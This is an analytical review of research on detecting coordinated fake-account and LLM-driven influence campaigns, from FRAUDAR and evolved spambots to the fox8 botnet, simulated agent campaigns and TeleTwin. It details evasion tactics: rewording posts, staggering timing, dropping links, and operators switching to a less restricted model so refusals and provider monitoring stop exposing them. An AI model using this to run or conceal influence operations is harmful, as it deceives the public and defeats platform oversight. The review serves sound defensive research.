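λ is the smallest share of a customer's followers that are fake. Hooi and colleagues reason that people who buy followers want a noticeable increase, and they set λ at one half.

On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts reviewing 100 to 1,000 products had to leave out more than 98% of the possible reviews to stay within the limit. That leaves fewer than one review per product on average, which would be worth very little to someone buying fake reviews. Of the four networks in the test, the limit was loosest on Amazon.

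The densest group in the network mostly determines how strict the limit is, even if that group's members are honest. In the Twitter snapshot, FRAUDAR found a group of 4,031 accounts with 68% of the possible follows to 4,313 others. With a group that dense in the network, the formula would allow another 3,000 accounts to each follow all of the same 3,000 customers, for a total of nine million fake follows. A platform could remove the dense group and search again, and the limit would tighten if the next group was much sparser.

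Hooi and colleagues checked the Twitter group by sampling 125 followers and 125 followed accounts from it. They mixed these with 200 accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged and labelled them all without knowing which was which.

| Accounts | Judged fraudulent, or deleted or suspended | Had advertised a follower-selling service |
|---|---|---|
| Followers in the group | 57% | 41% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% | 26% |
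| Unflagged, with similar follower counts | 25% | very few |
| Unflagged, chosen at random | 12% | very few |

The labels came from profiles and tweets, while FRAUDAR used only the follow links, so this is a fairer check than many in the field. But the paper's abstract overstates the result. According to the abstract, most of the detected accounts had tweets showing that they used follower-buying services. This is true only of the followers, at 62%, and only after excluding accounts whose profiles were unavailable. Some of the accounts that advertised the services may also have belonged to real people who wanted more followers.

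The researchers also planted 200 fake users and 200 fake products in a sample of Amazon reviews with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. FRAUDAR's F1 was above 0.95 once the fake users had written at least 4% of the possible reviews of the fake products, or about eight per product. The results were similar whether the accounts had no camouflage, reviewed other products at random, favoured popular ones, or were existing users treated as hijacked. SpokEn reached 0.9 only against denser attacks without camouflage. Precision would be lower on a real site, where fake users are far rarer.

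Neither FRAUDAR nor fBox uses timestamps. An operator who delivers likes slowly enough to evade CopyCatch still adds the same links to the graph, so the completed attack is as dense as a fast one. A density search therefore catches the slow attack that CopyCatch misses, but only after much of it has taken place.

### Bots evolved to look human

There is no comparable formula for the cost of evading digital DNA, which compares the order of accounts' actions. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues tested the method by simulating bots that adapt to it.

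One study used a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the ones that do better. Each candidate was a group of simulated accounts, and each account was a string of 2,000 letters, with one letter for each post, reply or repost. All the accounts started with the same string. In every generation the program changed a few letters, exchanged accounts between groups, and spliced together pieces of different accounts' strings. It kept a new version of a group only if the lengths of the substrings its accounts shared came closer to those of the substrings shared by 3,474 genuine users. After 20,000 generations, the overall similarity within the simulated groups was within 3% of the similarity among the genuine users.

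The researchers then mixed evolved bots with genuine accounts and ran digital DNA on the mixture. The table compares the result with the method's score on ordinary bots, which is the same as its score on the Amazon bots in the 2017 benchmark.

| Digital DNA | Ordinary bots | Evolved bots |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.512 |
| Recall | 0.858 | 0.210 |
| Specificity | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.298 |
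| MCC | 0.867 | 0.012 |

The method flagged 21% of the evolved bots and 20% of the genuine users, so it did no better than chance. In a companion paper, *On the capability of evolved spambots to evade detection via genetic engineering*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues varied the algorithm's settings and found that some of the resulting bots escaped a behaviour-based detector.

The paper also reports that two methods that examine the content of posts failed on the evolved bots. One of them, the clustering method by Miller's team, did slightly better on the evolved bots (MCC 0.254) than on ordinary ones (0.059). It is unclear how these methods could score the bots at all, since the evolved part of each bot is a string of letters with no words or links.

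The evolved bots could evade detection more easily than real ones because they had nothing to promote. Cresci and colleagues write that their algorithm could produce bots that carry out a task, such as reposting in bulk, but they did not impose one in these experiments. The bots from the Rome election had to repost every tweet by their candidate. That requirement gives a bot less freedom to rearrange its actions, and the experiments did not measure how much reach it would lose by hiding. Evolved bots that all reposted the same candidate within minutes would still stand out in a coordination network.

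The evolved bots imitated a crowd, but their individual accounts still differed from those of genuine users. Cresci and colleagues measured the entropy of each string, which reaches its maximum of 1 when an account uses all its kinds of action equally often and in no regular order. The evolved bots averaged about 1 and the genuine users 0.8, because each person tends to favour some kinds of action over others. The researchers suggest adding entropy to the detector, but they didn't build that version or retrain anything on the evolved bots. Their results therefore don't show how much of the lost accuracy a defender could recover, or how quickly an evolved bot could learn to match human entropy.

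There is some evidence from other work that training on simulated bots helps. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites a project by Wu's team, which used a neural network to generate artificial bots and improved other detectors by training them on these bots. According to the same review, researchers want to do this because they usually start building a detector only after finding bots that the old ones miss, so those bots operate undetected in the meantime. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2021), in *The coming age of adversarial social bot detection*, call for researchers to look for weaknesses in advance. However, simulated bots are useful only if they resemble the ones that operators go on to build.

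### What operators have changed in practice

Operators vary their behaviour, though it's often hard to tell whether they do so to avoid detection. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* cites a study by Weber and Falzon in which coordinated accounts adjusted the intervals between their posts, and another by Burghardt's team in which they changed their language to imitate genuine communities. It also cites Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, who documented large numbers of Twitter accounts that abruptly took on a new identity and purpose.

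The seller BoostLikes delivered its likes slowly and charged more than its competitors. Customers evidently accepted both, which makes this a clearer case of paying to avoid notice, but the higher price could also reflect better-looking accounts.

Other operators took few precautions. Schoch's team caught accounts copying one another within a minute, and most of them could have avoided that search by waiting a little longer. Their operators may not have known that anyone was looking, or may not have cared. Panayiotou's team could see some operations only in longer time windows. Their operators may have been more careful, but staff working in shifts could produce the same pattern without trying to hide.

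Changing its habits may also give an account away. The paper on behaviour change divides each account's history into segments, measures how much each segment differs from the previous one or from all earlier ones, and trains a classifier on the pattern of differences. Genuine users changed moderately, while bots hardly changed in some collections and changed drastically in others. TEN_GOP, an account run by Russian trolls, switched between periods of human-looking activity and periods of repetition.

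On 32 influence operations from Twitter's archive, the classifier's average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for a search for shared reposts, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.76 for synchronised activity. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled accounts from the same operation and the other three methods normally use no labels. The tests also had equal numbers of operation and control accounts, so flagging every account would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than the repost and hashtag searches scored. The result suggests that accounts in one operation change in similar ways, but it does not show that the method would find an operation nobody had labelled.

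### From accounts to money

The costs below are for buying the 1,000 accounts in the CopyCatch example and the 25,000 that allow immediate delivery, at the 2015 prices Viswanath's team found for new and four-year-old accounts. Beutel and colleagues, who developed CopyCatch, note that it would also work on Twitter follows.

| Type of account | 1,000 accounts | 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| New, on Twitter | $90 | $2,250 |
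| Old, on Twitter | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| New, on Facebook | $510 | $12,750 |
| Old, on Facebook | $15,000 | $375,000 |

Whether this cost deters a seller depends on what the accounts earn. Cresci's 2020 review gives a price of $12 per thousand fake followers, so a seller who supplies 1,000 followers to each of 100 customers would earn $1,200. If the same 1,000 new Twitter accounts could follow every customer, they would cost the seller $90. Under the example rule, each account can make only four quick follows, so the seller would need 25,000 accounts, spend $2,250 and lose money. Each account would earn 4.8 cents, about half of what it costs.

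The same seller could still make money slowly. Over 53 weeks, each of the 1,000 accounts could follow all 100 customers and earn $1.20, but the customers would have to wait a year and the accounts would have to survive that long. So a rule like CopyCatch's doesn't necessarily put a patient seller out of business, but it makes the product much worse. These sums combine account prices from 2015 with a follower price from 2020, at the cheap end of the market, so they are a better guide to how much the rule reduces profit than to the actual profit.

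A government or well-funded campaign that wants influence rather than income can easily afford $2,250, and can afford even $25,000. Slow delivery may hurt it more. A purchased audience can grow over a year, but a campaign that wants to push a hashtag on the day of a debate cannot spread its reposts over the following months.

Platforms can make evasion more expensive by raising the cost of accounts, for example by asking for a phone number at sign-up. An extra ten cents per account costs the careless seller in the example $100 and the one who avoids detection $2,500. A check on join dates, such as Stamper's, has a similar effect, since old accounts cost 11 times as much as new ones on Twitter and 29 times as much on Facebook. But the operator doesn't need every account to be old, because an honest crowd also contains some newcomers and only the mixture of join dates has to look right.

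An operator who hijacks real people's accounts doesn't need to buy any. Hijacking was probably behind most of the CopyCatch clusters that Facebook's investigators reviewed. Hijacked accounts come with genuine friends, old join dates and ordinary activity that helps hide the coordinated activity. The operator has to write and spread malicious software to get them, and loses them when the owners notice or the platform repairs the damage.

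Labour is the hardest cost to estimate. If paid workers tend to copy and paste, as Schoch's team argues, a campaign without duplicates needs better workers or closer supervision. Someone has to write a different version of each message, give each account its own interests and keep the personalities distinct for months. None of the studies here measured how many hours that takes, and an operator can now give much of the work to a language model.

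## Do accounts run by language models still give themselves away as a group?

A language model can word a message differently for every account, invent a biography for each one and answer strangers in character. But the accounts still need something to promote, as well as email addresses, phone numbers and internet connections.

| Signal | What a language model changes |
|---|---|
| Copied text | Each account can post its own wording at almost no cost |
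| Fixed schedules | Accounts can post in reaction to news and replies, though ordinary software could already add random delays |
| Repeated personas | Each account can have its own history, interests and style |
| Shared targets, such as a link or a candidate | Nothing, if the campaign exists to promote that target |
| Mutual amplification | Nothing directly; accounts can stop reposting each other, but they lose the boost |
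| Common infrastructure | Nothing; a commercial model adds another company that may notice the operator |
| Common goal | The wording varies, but the posts still push the same way |

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* contrasts "CopyPasta", the same message repeated word for word, with "AIPasta", the same message reworded by a model each time.

### Botnets that gave themselves away

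ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with a stock phrase, and some careless operators let their accounts post the refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of these and judged that 76 belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Several of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the botnet fox8, after one of them.

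Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. They posted about cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and mixed original posts, replies and reposts. Botometer, which scores accounts one at a time, gave nearly all of them human-like scores. GPTZero also failed to recognise their tweets as machine-written, even those that contained ChatGPT's refusals.

OpenAI's text detector did better at first, separating the bots from an equal number of people with an F1 of 0.84 when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets. But when they applied the same cut-off to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, the detector labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had posted only one or two short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

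The accounts left more traces as a group. On average, each bot followed 13 others in the botnet, with little variation. The bots were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as members of a comparison group were. The three websites shared an IP address and were registered within two days of each other.

Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination patterns can expose such accounts, but they did not run a coordination detector. They had also selected the accounts because they shared links, so the shared links are not independent evidence. They compared the bots with scattered people who had mentioned AI, but members of a close-knit community might have replied to each other as often as the bots did. A detector could probably still have used the links to the three sites. Only about 3% of an average bot's tweets contained them, but few other people shared them, and many coordination networks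 give rare items extra weight.

In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two domain names. The department said the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the network and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used a custom AI system to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American, and then promoted Russian government positions through them. X suspended the remaining accounts. Even if the system varied the profiles well, the operators still depended on it and on domains that investigators could seize. The case is weaker evidence about fully automated campaigns, because the department described AI mainly as a way of creating the profiles.

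*Digital yard signs*, by researchers at Clemson University, describes another network, with at least 686 accounts that had published more than 130,000 posts since January 2024 to influence that year's US election. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), the accounts also replied to posts about sports to look more genuine. In June the operators replaced ChatGPT with Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. This reduced the risk of refusals like those that exposed fox8, and OpenAI could no longer monitor the work. Few people engaged with the posts.

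Operators were still making mistakes after fox8. DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that the researcher who found another pro-Trump network that year called it "big, but crude". *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of an AI-driven influence campaign, uses repeated wording and leaked instructions in the published text as evidence of how the operators produced it. These cases involve careless operators. More careful ones would be missing from the record, so the known botnets cannot show how many careful operators there are.

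### Agents that ran a campaign together

Researchers can study more capable operations by simulating them. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small version of X with 50 agents, each using a language model to decide what to post and repost and whom to follow. They instructed ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

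The researchers tried three levels of cooperation, running each three times:

- With a common goal, each campaign agent knew the objective but not who else was working on it.
- With teammate awareness, each also knew the names of the other nine.
- With collective decision-making, the agents also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics. A separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

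| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62–0.64 |

All three measures separated the campaign agents from the ordinary ones on average. The first two did so even when the campaign agents didn't know they had teammates. Similarity of meaning hardly rose with closer cooperation, so most of it came from the shared task. Under the common goal, 82% of the campaign agents' reposts were of each other, though they made up only 18% of the accounts they could have chosen. When they knew their teammates, the figure was 96%.

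Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate almost as much when they only know who their teammates are as when they plan together. They write that the agents received no coordination guidelines, but in the appendix they describe the teammate-awareness prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the agents were given more than a list of names.

The comparison with ordinary agents also makes the campaign stand out more than it might in practice. If the researchers averaged over every pair of ordinary agents, about half of those pairs were on opposite sides. Twenty sincere supporters of the candidate would have resembled one another more closely than the ordinary agents did on average.

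When the agents in Orlando and colleagues' experiment planned together, they proposed reposting each other's most successful posts and adopting shared key phrases, which are some of the easiest patterns to detect. Nobody had told the agents to avoid a detector, and the researchers did not run one. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could have forbidden both behaviors, but the researchers did not measure how much reach the accounts would have lost as a result.

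### Planted campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested detectors on campaigns whose members they knew. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels published between March and August 2025, a period that included a war between Israel and Iran. Telegram channels broadcast posts to subscribers and forward posts from one another.

In the first experiment, they added fake channels to this real data without posting anything on Telegram. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news, written by a language model. It also published posts, usually four a day, that pushed the campaign's fictional claim, such as that an invented relief group was diverting aid. They varied the wording, language and timing of the posts, the number of channels and the use of links, then ran five detectors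 on 20 versions of the campaign.

| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign is careless | AUC when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 when posts carry a link | no better than chance without one |
| Posting in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they post over six hours |
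| Similar words within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts that name the same invented organisations | 0.74–0.80 for vaguer claims |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague campaign post a day |

The last detector uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, whether they are in English or Russian. It counts similar posts for each pair of channels, adjusts for how much each channel publishes, and adds up each channel's five strongest links. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, despite rewording, translation and irregular timing.

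The AUC overstates how well the detector did on the quieter campaigns. In the hardest case, where each channel restated the claim in its own voice once a day, the AUC was 0.87, but the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included an average of only 0.3 fake ones. To catch eight of ten fake channels, the detector would have had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, or about 32 of 195.

The test design may partly explain even the detector's success with the louder campaigns. The same model wrote the ordinary posts for all the fake channels, mostly from the same headlines, so these posts may also have resembled one another. That similarity was not enough for the detector to find the quiet campaigns, but it may have raised its AUC on them.

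Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that an operator with a language model can freely remove identical text, shared links and synchronized posting. Doing so takes no extra work, but it can make a campaign less effective. The fox8 accounts existed to send people to three websites, so dropping the links would have defeated their purpose. Staggering posts likewise hurts a campaign that needs a sudden burst of attention.

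Quiet campaigns also lose three quarters of their output if each channel goes from four campaign posts a day to one. An operator could make up for this with four times as many channels, and new accounts are cheap enough that a government would hardly notice the expense. The detector counts only each channel's five strongest links, so adding channels might not raise each one's score much. The published results do not settle this, because the quiet campaigns were small.

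The false alarm rate varied by type of channel. For the hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compares words had the opposite bias during the war, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were very small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that relay the same agencies or echo the same government, which they may do openly.

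### When the background is also machine-written

The second experiment simulated the ordinary channels as well. TeleTwin contains 100 agents, each modelled on a real channel's description, past posts, activity and forwarding habits. It also replays the messages of 20 official and state-run channels. The agents were not instructed to react to the war, yet their daily volume of posts about it had a correlation of 0.86 with the real figures, compared with 0.64 for a simpler statistical model. But on the first day of the war, posts about it rose 10.6-fold on the real channels and only 2.2-fold in the simulation.

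When Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns among these agents, none of the detectors worked. The detector that compares meanings had found similar campaigns perfectly in the real data, but here its AUC fell to about 0.6. To catch 80% of the fake channels, it would have had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

This is partly because the fake channels published more ordinary posts, about 45 a day instead of ten, so campaign posts made up about 8% of their output instead of 29%. The bigger reason is that the same model wrote for every agent, and the agents reacted to the same news. Even in a simulation with no campaign, the typical ordinary channel scored about 40 times higher for suspicious similarity than in the real data.

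Antonakaki and Ioannidis see this as a warning about real platforms. If more people use language models to write their posts, ordinary posts may become more alike and campaigns harder to detect. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, since real users would use different models and edit what the models write.

The simulated campaigns also spread to ordinary agents. When some of these agents could see the fake channels' posts, they rarely forwarded them, but between 10 and 15 published their own versions of the claim. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found many of these agents among the false alarms and argue that detectors tend to mistake people persuaded by a campaign for its members. Their results support this only weakly, because in one set of runs the detector flagged 11 of the 15 agents that had repeated the claim but also about half of the others.

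### Adding up weak signs of machine writing

The detectors in TeleTwin look for channels that resemble each other. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) instead first uses a detector to classify each message as machine-written or not, then looks for concentrations of machine-written messages among users, within time windows and around topics.

Many weak judgements can add up to a strong one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of posts by people and catches 30% of posts by a model. A single flag is then weak evidence. But among accounts with 100 posts each, about one person in 500 would have 20 or more flagged posts, compared with about 99% of the machine-run accounts.

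This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. If a person's style leads it to misclassify one post, it will probably misclassify others by the same person. OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged many ordinary accounts even after Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, although many of those accounts had very few tweets to average.

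Grimme used GPT models to write messages, planted them in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. The best detector was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often train to classify text. Combined with the three kinds of grouping, it recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US election, the method detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

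The planted campaigns are better evidence than the election data, because nobody has a list of the real campaigns in that data. A cluster of machine-written posts also may not be a campaign. Most of the people Yang and Menczer checked were openly sharing ChatGPT's answers, and supporters of a cause may use the same tool to help them write. Grimme's approach could complement the search for similar meanings, since it might flag accounts that say different things with the help of the same model. It would be less useful on a platform where most people write with that model's help.

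### Would swarms defeat coordination detection?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that the next operations will be much harder to find. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

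Schroeder and colleagues expect realistic photographs, local slang and irregular posting to remove much of the similarity that detectors look for. They also expect attackers to train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. In an earlier simulation, bots evolved to imitate genuine users' sequences of actions, which made the digital DNA method no better than guessing.

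The opposing argument is that a campaign cannot affect anything unless its accounts push in the same direction. Schoch and colleagues write that coordination is difficult to hide because it "is inherent to any information campaign", and because organisers rarely have the resources to make paid workers vary their behaviour. Language models undermine the second reason, since software doesn't get bored and resort to copying and pasting as paid workers might, but the first reason still applies.

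TeleTwin's results on real data partly support the first reason. Campaigns that reworded, translated and staggered their posts still shared a claim, and the detector found them when they repeated it four times a day. At one post a day, the claim no longer stood out from what ordinary channels had in common. A common goal therefore leaves a trace, but a detector can use it only if the campaign's accounts are more alike than real people who agree with one another.

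TeleTwin's campaigns were also simpler than the swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe, because all the channels in a campaign promoted the same claim. A swarm could give each community a different message that served the same end, and its posts might then have little meaning in common. Detectors would have to compare the purposes of the posts, which thousands of sincere supporters may share. Neither simulation tested this tactic. It might also be less effective for the operator, because many people repeating one claim can make it look like a consensus, while many different claims may not.

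Schroeder and colleagues still recommend that platforms look for coordination, through constant monitoring for improbable patterns and outside audits. The aim is to make campaigns more complicated and expensive to run, and more likely to be discovered. They also want stronger ways to verify that accounts belong to people, while letting those people post anonymously. Such checks affect costs that a language model does not reduce, such as the cost of getting enough accounts.

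### What simulated platforms leave out

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave, because defenders cannot see inside them. The TeleTwin results are a reason for caution. The detector that found the reworded campaigns in real data failed in the simulation, mainly because the simulated public was so uniform. Researchers with only the simulation might have concluded that comparing meanings is useless.

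Simulations are also poor evidence of how people would respond. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, sympathetic agents often adopted the campaign's hashtag the first time they encountered a campaign account. Real audiences can be much less responsive. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign that found 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Without a realistic audience, a simulation cannot show how much influence an operator loses by posting less or dropping links, which is a large part of the cost of evasion.

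The simulated platforms also never suspended any accounts, so the operators could not learn from suspensions what the platform was looking for. Real operators can, and real platforms change their defences in response. Both simulations used a single open model from 2024, well behind the best models of 2026, so current agents might be better at varying their behaviour.

The simulations also leave out the private data that platforms hold, such as login addresses, and operators must spend money to keep their accounts separate in that data. If a detector fails on simulated public posts, that is therefore only weak evidence that a platform would fail too. The failure matters more for outside researchers, who have only the public posts.
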